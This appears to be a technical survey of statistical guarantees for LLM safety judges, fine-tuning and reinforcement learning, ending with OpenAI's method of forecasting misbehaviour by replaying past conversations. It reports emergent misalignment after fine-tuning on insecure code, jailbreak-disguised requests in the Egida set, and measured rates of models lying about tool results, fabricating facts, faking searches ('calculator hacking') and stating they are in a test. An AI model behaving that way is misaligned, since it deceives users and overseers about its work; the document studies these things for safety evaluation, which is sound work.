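The researchers use a PAC-Bayes bound that is tighter than the finite-hypothesis bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, every judge satisfies

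kl(R̂ ‖ R) ≤ ( b × ln 2 + ln((2 + √(2m)) / δ) ) / m

where kl(q ‖ p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)). Here b is the full length of the adaptor's description in bits, including a code for its length, and m is the number of labelled pairs. The certificate is the largest R that satisfies the inequality.

For b = 110, m = 792 and δ = 0.05, the right-hand side is about 0.105. If the judge errs on 17% of the sample, the certificate is about 38%, compared with 39% from the finite-hypothesis bound. The certificate depends far more on how short the description is than on which inequality is used.

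Lamb and colleagues computed certificates for four public datasets. Egida contains dangerous requests, many of them disguised to get past a model's safety training. The OpenAI Moderation set contains users' prompts without responses. Aegis 2.0 and BeaverTails contain prompts with responses. The ranges below cover the five judges with the smallest type of adaptor.

| Dataset | Source of the responses | Labelled rows in the bound | Error on test rows | Certified maximum error |
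|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | Ten open-weight models | 792 | 14.3–20.4% | 36.0–39.5% |
| OpenAI Moderation | None | 1,344 | 13.4–20.2% | 25.8–30.5% |
| Aegis 2.0 | Mistral-7B | 28,984 | 13.9–28.2% | 17.8–32.2% |
| BeaverTails | Alpaca-7B | 300,567 | 16.2–21.3% | 16.9–22.6% |

Ordinary adaptors made fewer errors, 14.0% to 14.6% on BeaverTails, but took 0.8 to 28 million bits to describe on that dataset. Their certified maximum error rate was 100% on every dataset.

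Testing on held-out data can give a tighter guarantee than the certificate. Setting aside about 10% of the labelled data was enough on Egida and OpenAI Moderation, and about 1% was enough on Aegis. Lamb and colleagues prefer the certificate because it leaves all the data available for training, which matters when labels are scarce, and because it shows how the guarantee depends on the adaptor's complexity.

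The frozen safety model adds nothing to b, which is valid only if the model doesn't depend on the labelled sample. Lamb and colleagues write that the four datasets are standard tests for such models and that they know of no overlap with the models' training data. If a safety model's makers had used Egida to choose among 1,000 versions, counting that choice would add 10 bits to b, and the certificate in the example would rise from 38% to about 39%. Training the safety model on Egida itself would be much more serious, because nobody could say how many bits to add.

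### What the judges' data are samples of

The Egida dataset comes closest to a random draw. In *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs*, Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues (2025) collected 2,949 dangerous requests from nine public datasets and expanded them to 61,830 by applying known methods of attack. They picked 1,000 of these at random, had ten models answer them and labelled the responses by hand. Design-based theory therefore supports a guarantee about the Egida list, but not about the attacks people will attempt, because the researchers chose which attacks to include.

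The certificate covers the mixture of all ten generators, and Lamb and colleagues point out that it does not transfer to any single one. If each model wrote a tenth of the responses, the judge could be wrong about every response from three of them and still meet a certified maximum error rate of 36%.

*BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) has far fewer independent draws than labelled rows. Its 333,963 rows contain only 99,734 distinct pairs of a prompt and a response, because several crowdworkers labelled each pair, and those pairs come from 16,851 prompts. The training and test rows that Lamb and colleagues used add up to exactly 333,963, so their m appears to count labels. If the training rows contain about nine-tenths of the prompts, there are roughly 15,000 independent draws. Using that number as m would raise one judge's certified maximum from 17.4% to about 22%, leaving the certificate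 informative.

The theory assumes each pair has one correct label, but the BeaverTails crowdworkers agreed with one another about safety only 81.7% of the time. If two workers disagree about 18% of pairs, even a perfect judge must disagree with each worker at least 9% of the time on average. Much of the judges' measured error may therefore reflect disagreement among people.

A judge's error rate also depends on the mix of safe and unsafe items. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (2022) compared random samples of OpenAI's traffic with samples that an algorithm had picked as useful for training. About 3.4% of the random samples contained undesired content, compared with about 40% of the picked ones. A judge that misses 5% of unsafe items and wrongly flags 20% of safe ones would have an error rate of 14% on the picked mix and 19.5% on the random one.

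### Narrow training and unrelated questions

A certified risk bound for the fine-tuning distribution limits the error on a class of prompts only if that class has a large enough share of the distribution. If the class has share w and the overall risk is at most R, the error rate within the class is at most R/w. With a certified risk of 2%, the error rate is at most 20% for a class with a 10% share, but the model could fail on every prompt in a class with a 1% share. The bound gives no limit for a class that is absent from the distribution.

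In experiments, fine-tuning has greatly changed behaviour on kinds of prompts absent from the fine-tuning set. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on coding answers that contained security vulnerabilities. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the models then wrote insecure code and also gave toxic and harmful responses to general prompts, which researchers call emergent misalignment. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) puts the rate at about 20% for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 50% for GPT-4.1.

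Betley and colleagues also trained models on secure code, and on insecure code with an educational framing. Neither group showed the effect. The second control is especially informative because the code was still insecure and only its apparent purpose had changed. The models learned the original coding task well, so a certificate for that task could have been tight, but it would not have predicted their behavior on the other prompts.

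Later work supports the basic finding but suggests the rates are less reliable. Researchers usually ask a fine-tuned model a few open-ended questions and have another model grade its answers. *Position* (2026), a critique of the evidence in this field, sampled 150 answers to each of eight questions from the original experiments and counted an answer as misaligned if it scored above 50 out of 100 for coherence and below 30 for alignment. After training on a harmless set about aesthetic preferences, 54 of 918 coherent answers (5.9%) were misaligned, as were 47 of 1,039 (4.5%) after training on a set about scatological preferences. Another team had reported 4.0% after training on deliberately misaligned code.

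These results suggest that harmless narrow data can also have side effects, contrary to what the secure-code control seemed to show. At such low rates, though, the grading model's mistakes matter, so the key comparison is with the same model before fine-tuning. The 1,200 answers also come from only eight questions, so they give a fairly precise rate for those questions but little information about others.

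In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) warn that measured rates of misalignment depend on the questions, the grader and the thresholds, and that the usual tests can mistake a loss of ability for misalignment. They tracked eight kinds of misaligned behaviour across eight models and 13 fine-tuning datasets, and found that models with similar overall rates often misbehaved in very different ways.

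The effect also depends on details that few people would include in a description of the training distribution. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a handful of good examples seemed to undo the misalignment almost immediately, but the researchers traced most of this recovery to a difference in response length between the datasets. When they matched the lengths without changing the meaning, models again went through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment.

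One explanation is that a single feature inside the model influences its behaviour on many subjects. In an experiment the survey describes, researchers used nine very small adaptors to misalign a model with 14 billion parameters, then extracted a direction from its internal activations. Adding this direction to the original model made up to 50% of its responses misaligned, and removing it from the misaligned model eliminated the effect. A short description of the fine-tuning change therefore gives a tight certificate on the fine-tuning distribution, but does not guarantee that behaviour changes little elsewhere.

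Fine-tuning can also have beneficial side effects. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues trained models to refuse dangerous requests and tested them on topics and attack styles that were absent from training. With about 2,000 training examples, the attacks' success rate fell by 10% to 30%. A guarantee for the training distribution would not have covered this improvement.

A useful theory would predict which prompts outside a fine-tuning set will be affected by training on it. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) examines whether the model, before fine-tuning, already represents the narrow data and the unrelated questions as similar. Total variation distance can't measure this similarity, because it is 1 for any two sets of prompts that don't overlap.

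### Which distribution belongs to a fine-tuned model

One could define a fine-tuned model's risk over the fine-tuning set, the pretraining mixture or a weighted combination. The fine-tuning set is closest to the task, but it leaves out most of what people ask. The pretraining mixture is broader, but loss on it measures how well a model predicts web text. Meta's chat models had looser bounds on that loss than the base models, though people prefer to talk to the chat models.

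Combining the training stages into one distribution requires a weight for each stage. Weighting by token count would give fine-tuning, like midtraining, almost no weight. Even if each of Olmo 3's 2.27 million instruction examples had a response of 32,768 tokens, the limit the team set, the responses would total about 74 billion tokens, or 1.2% of the pretraining mix. Weighting each stage by its effect on behaviour seems more sensible, but that effect depends on the prompts used to measure it.

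The theorems hold for every choice of weights, so they don't determine which weights to use. Suppose a developer can measure the same kind of error on both distributions and has certified that the risk is at most 17% on the fine-tuning set and 40% on the pretraining mixture, each with 97.5% confidence. Both bounds then hold together with at least 95% confidence. If they do, a combination that gives the fine-tuning set weight w and the pretraining mixture weight 1 − w has a risk of at most 17w + 40(1 − w) percent, for every w between 0 and 1. The model's training history gives no reason to prefer any particular w.

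Ben-David and colleagues worked out how to weight two sources of training data to minimise a bound on error over a target distribution, but someone must first choose that distribution. Lamb and colleagues avoid this choice by treating the pretrained model as part of the fixed starting point from which they measure the adaptor's description length, so that only the labelled pairs define the risk. This works well for a judge with one stated task, but a general assistant has no such task. Its developers would have to decide how much weight to give the open-ended questions that revealed emergent misalignment, which neither the coding data nor the pretraining mixture was designed to represent.

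## Reinforcement learning on the model's own outputs

In reinforcement learning, the model generates most of its training data during training, whereas the data for pretraining and fine-tuning exist beforehand. This makes one part of the data-generating distribution unusually clear. Anyone with the weights can compute the probability of each output, though these probabilities change with every update.

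### One training step

The last training stage of Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter Think model is typical. Ettinger and colleagues prepared a fixed list of 104,869 prompts. At each step, the current policy generates several rollouts for each prompt in a batch, and a grader scores them. The algorithm subtracts the prompt's average score from each rollout's score, then adjusts the weights to make above-average rollouts more likely and below-average ones less likely. The updated policy generates the rollouts for the next batch.

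The team chose the mix of prompts by hand, as in the earlier stages. It has 30,186 prompts each for mathematics and exact instruction-following, 23,110 for programming and 21,387 for general chat. In a draft of the chat set, one role-playing character appeared 1,284 times among 57,819 prompts, so the team limited each character to ten appearances. Grading also differs by subject. A program compares mathematical answers with a reference, test cases check code, simple functions check whether responses follow the instructions, and another language model scores chat responses from 0 to 1.

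The list of prompts is fixed, but which of them affect the model changes during training. If every rollout for a prompt gets the same score, none is above average and the prompt has no effect, so the software discards that group of rollouts and tries other prompts until the batch is full. With eight rollouts per prompt and pass-or-fail scoring, a policy that solves a prompt with probability p produces a group with mixed scores with probability 1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸. That is 99% at p = 0.5, 34% at p = 0.95 and 8% at p = 0.99. As the policy improves, training therefore shifts towards prompts that it sometimes fails. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes other methods that adjust the difficulty of prompts during training.

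### The law of a rollout

The probability of a whole rollout is a product of three factors:

P_θ(rollout) = P₀(x) × ∏ π_θ(aₜ | everything so far) × ∏ E(oₜ | everything so far)

P₀(x) is the probability of the starting prompt x. π_θ is the probability that the policy with weights θ gives each of its tokens aₜ. E is the probability of each response oₜ from the environment, such as the output of a program the model ran. Training changes only π_θ and leaves the prompt list, the environment and the grader fixed.

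A developer can freeze the policy and generate new rollouts, picking a prompt at random from the list and resetting the environment each time. These rollouts are i.i.d. because a random number generator makes every choice. A sample of them therefore gives a design-based guarantee, like the one for documents drawn from a fixed corpus, but only for that policy on the listed prompts. The environment must return to the same starting state each time, which is possible for a sealed coding environment but not for a live website.

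The training data as a whole are not i.i.d., because each batch comes from a different policy that depends on the earlier batches. The data are not exchangeable either, since late rollouts differ systematically from early ones. The average score over a training run describes a mixture of policies, most of which nobody will use again.

Efficient training software mixes the policies further. Ettinger and colleagues generated rollouts on separate machines and loaded new weights onto them without waiting for unfinished rollouts. Rollouts averaged 14,628 tokens, so the beginning and end of a single rollout may come from different policies. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a trainer that takes batches from a buffer that other machines fill continuously. Neither team included the penalty that some recipes use to keep the policy close to its starting point. In one early Mellum2 run,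 a version meant to answer briefly began writing out its reasoning in its answers.

A grader's error rate on early rollouts also need not hold for later ones, because the policy changes during training. Lamb and colleagues' certificates for safety judges hold for one fixed generator, but reinforcement learning changes the generator at every update and favours whatever the judge scores highly, including bad responses that it wrongly rates as good.

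### Importance weighting

Importance weighting can in principle estimate a new policy's average score from old rollouts. It multiplies each rollout's score by a weight, which is the rollout's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one, and averages the results. The prompt and environment factors are the same in both probabilities and cancel, so the weight is a product of ratios of token probabilities. The estimate is correct on average as long as the old policy could have produced everything the new one produces.

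In *The sample size required in importance sampling*, Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) proved that importance sampling needs roughly e^L rollouts from the old policy, where L is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new distribution from the old. L is the average log weight over rollouts from the new policy, so a typical new rollout is about e^L times less likely under the old policy. Together, such rollouts have probability about e^−L under the old policy, so one appears about once in e^L draws. Until one appears, nearly all the weights are too small, so with far fewer than e^L draws, even the estimate of a quantity that always equals 1 will usually be too low.

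If the policies differ by only 0.01 nats per token, the difference over 1,000 tokens is 10 nats, and it takes about e^10, or 22,000, old rollouts to match one new one. At Olmo 3's average length of 14,628 tokens, the same difference per token would require about 10^63. These counts are approximate because the logarithm of a rollout's importance weight varies from rollout to rollout. If that logarithm is a sum of many small, nearly independent terms, its standard deviation in the 1,000-token case is about 4.5 nats, or a factor of about 90 in either direction.

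In the version of the theorem for rare failures, L measures how far the new policy's failures, taken alone, are from the old policy's rollouts. If the policy hasn't changed and fails once in a million rollouts, the number of rollouts needed, e^L, is one million, as expected. Sampling from a policy that fails more often in the same ways would take fewer. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) points out a gap between the theorem's upper and lower thresholds and closes it with a simple necessary and sufficient condition.

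One could also avoid importance weights by adding the total variation distance between the two policies to the risk. That distance is at most √(KL/2), which guarantees a distance of at most 0.05 only if the KL divergence is at most 0.005 nats over a whole rollout, or an average of five millionths of a nat per token at 1,000 tokens.

Training software uses importance weights in a less demanding way. Ettinger and colleagues weight single tokens to correct for small numerical differences between the programs that generate text and those that update the model. They cap the weights so that a few huge ones don't dominate an update, but this biases the result. Capping the weights of whole rollouts would be safer for a certificate. If scores are never negative, the capped estimate is too low on average, so it can still support a lower bound on the policy's average score, though the bound may be very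 loose.

For a finished policy, the simplest solution is to generate new rollouts. This takes computing time, and Ettinger and colleagues already used about 5 times as much computing for generation as for updates with their 32-billion-parameter model, and about 14 times as much with the smaller one. But one new rollout replaces thousands of old ones. Importance weighting is more attractive when the situation can't be repeated, as with records of past conversations.

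### Bounds for data collected along the way

Some theorems apply directly to adaptive data. *PAC-Bayesian Inequalities for Martingales* (Seldin, Laviolette and colleagues, 2011) extends PAC-Bayes bounds to martingales, which are sequences whose expected next value, given the past, equals the current value. The token-level bounds for pretrained models also rely on martingales.

Take a monitor, a program that flags harmful rollouts. For each training rollout, the fair bet is the difference between the monitor's expected error under the policy then in force and the error it actually makes. With high probability, for every monitor in a class at once,

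average over i of (expected error under policy θᵢ) ≤ observed average error + penalty.

The left-hand side averages over all the policies used during training. If the monitor errs on 1% of rollouts for the first nine-tenths of training and on 20% in the last tenth, the average is 2.9%. The theorem holds for this average, but the developer releases the final policy, on which the monitor errs 20% of the time.

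Importance weights can shift the target to the final policy. This is common in bandit problems, where a learner repeatedly chooses one of several options and sees only the result of that choice. If the learner chooses each option at least 1% of the time, no weight exceeds 100. A rollout of 1,000 tokens has no such minimum probability, so its weight can be extremely large. The penalty depends on the size of the possible bets, so large weights increase the penalty.

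The survey *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Bandit Problems* (2022) lists refinements. Bernstein versions use the variation in the bets as well as their largest possible size. Time-uniform versions hold simultaneously after every batch, so a developer can check the bound during training and stop whenever the result looks good without invalidating the guarantee.

### Errors that compound

A different problem arises when a model learns from someone else's outputs but must then continue from its own. Robotics researchers studied this as imitation learning, where a learner copies an expert's recorded actions. In 2010, Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell showed that a learner with error rate ε on the expert's situations can lose up to about εT² over a task of T steps, if the loss at each step is at most 1. A single mistake may put the learner in a situation the expert never encountered, where the measured error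 rate does not apply.

With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the bound allows a loss of 10 steps. If every mistake made all the remaining steps fail, the expected loss would be about 4.9 steps. If each mistake affected only the step on which it happened, the expected loss would be εT, or 0.1 steps. The difference grows with length: at 1,000 steps and the same error rate, the expected loss would be about 368 steps in the first case and 1 in the second.

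In 2011, Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Bagnell published a remedy called DAgger ("dataset aggregation"). The learner acts, the expert states what it would have done in each situation the learner reached, and the learner retrains on all the data so far. The error rate is now measured on the learner's own situations, and the total loss is at most εT times the loss from one mistake when the expert takes over afterwards. If one mistake loses 5 steps, the total loss in the example is at most 0.5. The method needs an expert who can answer for any situation and recover from the learner's mistakes.

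The token-level certificates for LLaMA2 and Pythia average over contexts that people wrote, but a model answering a question continues from its own earlier tokens. Ross and Bagnell described this mismatch, which reinforcement learning avoids because the policy generates its own contexts and the score reflects the whole rollout.

### When the model shapes its data

"Performative Prediction" (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives a general description of such feedback. It replaces the fixed distribution D with D(θ), which depends on the model in use, and distinguishes two goals. A model is performatively stable if it is the best one for the data that its own use produces, so that retraining on those data leaves it unchanged. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest loss when each model is evaluated on the data that its own use would produce.

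Suppose a bank forecasts that a borrower will default with probability θ, and charges more when θ is high, which makes default more likely. Let the true probability be 0.2 + 0.5θ, and let the loss be the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 for a default and 0 otherwise. If the bank starts at 0 and keeps retraining, its forecasts go from 0.2 to 0.3 to 0.35 and settle at 0.4. At that point 40% of borrowers default, so the forecast is exactly right, and the average loss is 0.24. A permanent forecast of 0 would be wrong, but it has the lowest possible average loss, 0.20, because only 20% of borrowers would default.

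Reinforcement learning aims for an optimal solution, since each update changes the distribution of rollouts to raise the average score. If it converges, repeatedly fine-tuning on conversations with the previous model instead leads to a stable point, where further retraining leaves the model unchanged. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges when the loss is smooth and strongly convex and the data distribution is not too sensitive to changes in the model.

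A bound computed on data from the previous model applies to D(θ_old), but the new model's data will come from D(θ_new). At a stable point these distributions are the same, so the bound applies to the new model's data until something else changes, such as what people ask.

### A bound for reinforcement-trained models

Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, avoid most of these difficulties by making the prompt the sampling unit and assuming that prompts are i.i.d. The rollouts used in training do not enter the calculation, and because the bound covers every model in a finite class at once, it holds however adaptive the training was. After training, they generate new rollouts to measure the trained model's performance.

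The randomness in the rollouts needs one more device. To choose a token, a program can add random noise from a fixed distribution, known as the Gumbel distribution, to the model's score for each possible token and pick the highest total. This chooses every token with exactly the probability that the model gives it. The rollout is then a fixed function of the prompt, the noise and the model, and the noise has the same distribution for every model. With probability at least 1 − δ, every model satisfies

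R(h) ≥ R̂(h) − Δ × (1 + 1/√n) × √( (C × ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(2/δ)) / (2m) )

R is now the average reward, so the inequality bounds it from below. There are m prompts with n rollouts each, C is the number of bits needed to describe the fine-tuning change, and Δ is the range of the reward.

The researchers worked with Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model. A standard adaptor again takes too many bits, so they trained a teacher model with reinforcement learning and then a student with only 3,984 adjustable numbers, each rounded to one of five values. The student writes rollouts and the teacher supplies a training signal at each token, much as the expert does in DAgger. The student kept 84% to 97% of the teacher's accuracy. In mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, its certified accuracy was 6 to 11 percentage points below its measured accuracy and 9 to 51 points above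 the original model's.

In the mathematics result, the main penalty is about 8.6 points, given a student description of 7,726 bits, 456,285 questions and 64 rollouts per prompt. Measuring accuracy on only 4,096 random questions adds about 2.2 points to the gap.

The bound depends heavily on the assumption that prompts are i.i.d. The general-knowledge set combines several existing collections, including medical, legal and logic questions, and is not a random sample from a larger population. The database set has 2,544,390 questions but only 16,583 databases. For a guarantee about new databases, the sample size is the number of databases, and the main penalty rises from about 4 points to about 46. The bound also does not apply if the original model's developers had trained it on the same public questions.

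Here too, an ordinary test would give a tighter guarantee. Each training run used at most 12,800 prompts (200 steps of 64), so the great majority of the mathematics questions were not used in training. Testing on 4,096 of the unused questions, chosen at random, would reduce the margin from 11 points to about 2, and the developer could then certify the stronger teacher too. The test's guarantee would cover only the collected questions, but without the i.i.d. assumption the bound covers only those questions too.

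Zhu and colleagues effectively run such a test when they evaluate each student on the other three subjects, which removes the penalty for the model's size. Nine of the twelve certified accuracies exceeded the original model's accuracy. Training on mathematics helped most, with a gain of 25.9 points on general knowledge, while every student trained on another subject had a certified accuracy below 13% on database queries. The researchers exclude environments that change over time, such as live online tools, and state that their bounds do not hold when the distribution changes unless there is labelled data from the new domain.

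In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a model trained on people's preferences supplies the reward. Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, proved that the generalization gap for this method shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so four times as much data halves it. They assume that the reward is a linear function of features and that the data cover these features adequately. A developer would have to check both assumptions before using the result, and the rate alone doesn't give the size of the gap for any particular model.

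### How far reasoning models generalize

How well such training carries over to new tasks varies widely across experiments. *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 open models trained with reinforcement learning, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, to the models they started from. Accuracy rose by an average of 2.87 percentage points on benchmarks from the subjects used in training and fell by 3.19 points on other subjects.

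Only ten of the 18 models improved even on their own subjects, and two models from one family gained 30 and 25 points. Without those two, the average change would be −0.2 points on the models' own subjects and −3.7 on other subjects. Developers had also trained the models in different ways and on different mixtures of data.

Hu and colleagues trained three copies of one small model, each on 40,000 problems from a single subject. The copy trained on mathematics gained 3.1 points on mathematics and lost 1.8 on everything else. It improved at programming but got worse at questions that need knowledge of law, medicine or finance. The copy trained on such knowledge questions got worse at them and better at mathematics. A different model trained on mathematics gained 6.5 points on mathematics and 1.4 on everything else, so training on one subject does not always lower scores on the others.

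Pang and Wang (2026), in *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, controlled the differences between training and test problems more closely. Their model, with 7 billion parameters, receives the code of a function that transforms a string of digits, along with an output, and must find two inputs that produce it. It trained on 18 functions, and the researchers tested it on others. Its accuracy was:

- about 90% on six new functions of the same kind;
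- above 80% when it had to find three to six inputs;
- 6% on functions that change the length of the string, the largest shift.

The model had learned to work backwards through the function, and did so on 85% of the ordinary test problems. On the three harder sets it did so less than 50% of the time, and often tried digit combinations one by one until it ran out of tokens. A classifier using the model's internal state could predict which approach the model would take before it had analysed the function, which suggests that the choice depended little on the problem.

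The total variation distance between the training prompts and every test set is 1, so it cannot explain why accuracy ranged from 90% to 6%. Pang and Wang call the first test set in-distribution because its functions are of the same kind as the training functions, although its prompts follow a different distribution. The sample for any claim about new functions of this kind is the six tested functions, however many problems the researchers made from each. Even if they had picked those six at random, Hoeffding's inequality would give a margin of error of about 50 percentage points.

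The researchers improved performance on the shifted problems by mixing in training problems whose functions have exactly one input for each output. This roughly doubled how often the model worked backwards on the shifted tests, even though the added problems resemble the multiple-answer tests less than the original training problems do. When three-quarters of the training problems were of this type, the model worked backwards even more often but made more mistakes in executing the steps, so an even mix was more accurate.

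The model's average score on six mathematics benchmarks was 35.1% before training, 35.9% after training on the original problems and 39.8% after training on the even mix. Some of these benchmarks are very small. On the 30 questions from a 2025 competition, the model's scores correspond to one, zero and three correct answers, respectively.

The reward matters as well as the prompts. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) varied the two separately, with the optimizer and the number of prompts fixed. Training on open-ended prompts with a learned reward model greatly improved conversation, and also reasoning and coding. Training with answers that a program can check improved reasoning, but conversation improved far less before levelling off.

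Ettinger and colleagues saw a similar trade-off within one model. When they trained only on exact instruction-following, higher scores on that skill came with lower scores on a chat benchmark. Training on all four subjects together kept both scores high. The single-subject runs earned higher rewards than the mixed run on their own training prompts but did no better on the benchmarks, so training reward was a poor predictor of which model would do better on new tasks.

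## Whether deployment prompts are draws from a known distribution

Developers know every prompt they use in reinforcement learning, but nobody has a list of future deployment prompts. A guarantee about deployment requires those prompts to follow the same distribution as a sample the developer already has, which could come from pretraining text, benchmarks or records of past conversations.

### Shared words and different laws

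A simple way to compare a corpus with a set of prompts is to count words. Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, did this for four corpora and a range of benchmarks. Let P(w) be the share of a corpus's words that are the word w, and Q(w) the same share for a benchmark. Their measure, unigram cross-entropy, is

−Σ Q(w) log₂ P(w) = H(Q) + KL(Q ‖ P)

where the sum runs over the benchmark's vocabulary. H(Q), the entropy of the benchmark's words, is the same for every corpus, so any difference between corpora comes from the Kullback–Leibler divergence. A corpus gets a high (bad) value if words that are common in the benchmark are rare in the corpus.

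The researchers trained models with 400 million, 1.33 billion and 3.36 billion parameters from scratch on samples of C4, DCLM and FineWeb-Edu, and the smallest model also on OpenWebText. Corpora with lower cross-entropy gave higher accuracy on all ten benchmarks. C4 is older than DCLM and FineWeb-Edu and has a poorer reputation, but it gave the best results on two benchmarks of everyday reasoning, and its word frequencies also matched those benchmarks best.

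These corpora differ in many ways besides word frequency, so Kim and colleagues also varied the match within a single corpus. They ranked the documents in FineWeb-Edu by how much each raised the cross-entropy with seven benchmarks, and kept the best 20%. Training on these documents helped mainly on the seven benchmarks used to select them. Models with 1.34 billion parameters averaged 61.9% on those benchmarks, against 59.1% for models trained on a random selection. On four other benchmarks the averages were 43.4% and 42.6%, a difference smaller than the variation between training runs.

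Nearly every word in the benchmarks occurs in all four corpora, but longer strings rarely do. In nine of 12 benchmarks, fewer than 0.3% of the questions shared 13 consecutive words with a sample of up to a million documents from any of the corpora. The full corpora are much larger than these samples, so the true overlap is probably higher.

Two sources can use the same words equally often and still have very different distributions. Shuffling the words on every page of FineWeb-Edu would leave its cross-entropy with every benchmark unchanged, but a classifier could separate the shuffled pages from the originals almost perfectly, so the total variation distance would be close to 1. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure ignores syntax and combinations of words, and it failed to rank the corpora correctly on tests of grammar, arithmetic and languages other than English. But if word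 frequencies differ, the distributions must differ too. Between the seven benchmarks used for selection and the other four, the total variation distance is 0.40 for a single random word, and it cannot be smaller for longer stretches of text.

Kim and colleagues did not study users' prompts, which clearly differ from web pages. About 3% of the conversations in one random sample from WildChat, a public collection of a million ChatGPT conversations from April 2023 to May 2024, consisted of a single greeting. Olmo 3's filters removed web documents that were too short, so a page containing only a greeting would not have reached its corpus.

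### Replaying past conversations with a new model

Conversations from the recent past are a more natural sample, but companies keep them private. In June 2026, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, described how OpenAI uses its own. The researchers pick user messages at random from recent ChatGPT conversations and cut each conversation off after the chosen message. An unreleased model writes the next response, and another model checks it for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as hateful content or lying about what a tool returned. The share of responses with a given misbehaviour is the forecast of its rate after release. After release, the researchers check a sample of the new model's real responses in the same way and compare the rates.

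This procedure, called Deployment Simulation, meets three of the four conditions for a certificate. The population is a stated set of past messages, the sampling unit is one message with the conversation before it, and the researchers draw the units at random. If the simulator behaves like the real product, the measured rate is a design-based estimate of how the new model would have done on the old traffic. The fourth condition is that new traffic follows the same distribution as the old traffic. This may not be exactly true, and the comparison after release tests how much any difference matters.

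The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 with the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which reason before they answer. The researchers forecast each later model's behaviour from conversations with the model before it. The GPT-5.2 conversations ended on 31 January, and the GPT-5.4 conversations used to check the forecast ran from 12 to 26 March.

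The sample leaves out a lot of traffic:

- users who do not allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models;
- Temporary Chats and conversations by OpenAI employees;
- ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organisations;
- requests that other companies' software sends through OpenAI's programming interface;
- Codex, OpenAI's coding agent;
- conversations with file attachments.

Williams and colleagues state that their estimates best represent this filtered subset of traffic and that their forecasts are conditional on the traffic they sampled. They applied the same exclusions to the traffic they used to check the forecasts, so a good match is not evidence about the conversations they left out.

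### How accurate the forecasts were

One test compared how well the simulation and a set of hard prompts predicted which misbehaviours would become more or less common. Earlier models had misbehaved on the hard prompts, and OpenAI already used them in its safety reports. In 13 cases, the rate of some kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of them (92%) and the hard prompts in 7 (54%). Over all 27 cases, including smaller changes, the simulation was right in 20 and the hard prompts in 16.

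In the large-change cases, the simulation was right whenever the hard prompts were, so the gap between 92% and 54% comes from five cases that only the simulation got right. Three of those concern extremist content. None of the models produced any on the hard prompts, so that test predicted no change each time, while the real rates moved between 0.1 and 4.6 per 100,000 responses. This shows a weakness of small sets of hard prompts, but it also means that the gap depends heavily on one kind of content.

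The researchers also compared forecast rates with actual rates. Across 60 combinations of a model and a misbehaviour, the correlation on a logarithmic scale was 0.91. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives a median error of a factor of 1.5. A forecast can reach a high correlation without predicting how models differ, because some misbehaviours are always about a hundred times as common as others. For GPT-5.4, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for the simulation and about 0.87 for a forecast that repeats GPT-5.2's rates. The table shows some of these rates per 100,000 responses.

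| Misbehaviour | Rate for GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Stating that it is in a test | 10.3 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Before looking at the results, Williams and colleagues registered the hypothesis that the simulation would beat a forecast of unchanged rates. The simulation had the lower error on 11 of the 20 misbehaviours but was not better on average. The p-value was 0.66, which means that if the two methods were equally good, the simulation would do at least this well by chance about two times in three. The p-value was 0.20 before the researchers corrected mistakes in the inputs, one of which had put GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts at 74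 instead of 267.7.

Replaying the conversations did better where rates changed a lot. It beat the forecast of unchanged rates for 8 of the 11 misbehaviours that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and for 3 of the 9 that changed less. The large changes matter most to a developer deciding whether to release a model, but nobody knows in advance which misbehaviours will change that much. Overall, recent rates predict most misbehaviours about as well as replaying the conversations does, but replaying them also gives early warning of some large changes.

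### Where the errors came from

The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Chance can't explain the gap, because 1.7 per 100,000 is about three cases in a sample of 200,000 responses, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 4.4 per 100,000.

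To find the cause of the errors, the researchers ran GPT-5.4 in the simulator on prompts from its own period of use. Any difference from its real behaviour on such prompts must come from the simulator. They then compared this run with GPT-5.4's run in the simulator on older prompts from GPT-5.2's period. Only the prompts differ between the two runs, so any difference beyond sampling error comes from the prompts. The simulator caused the largest errors. With a perfect simulator, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

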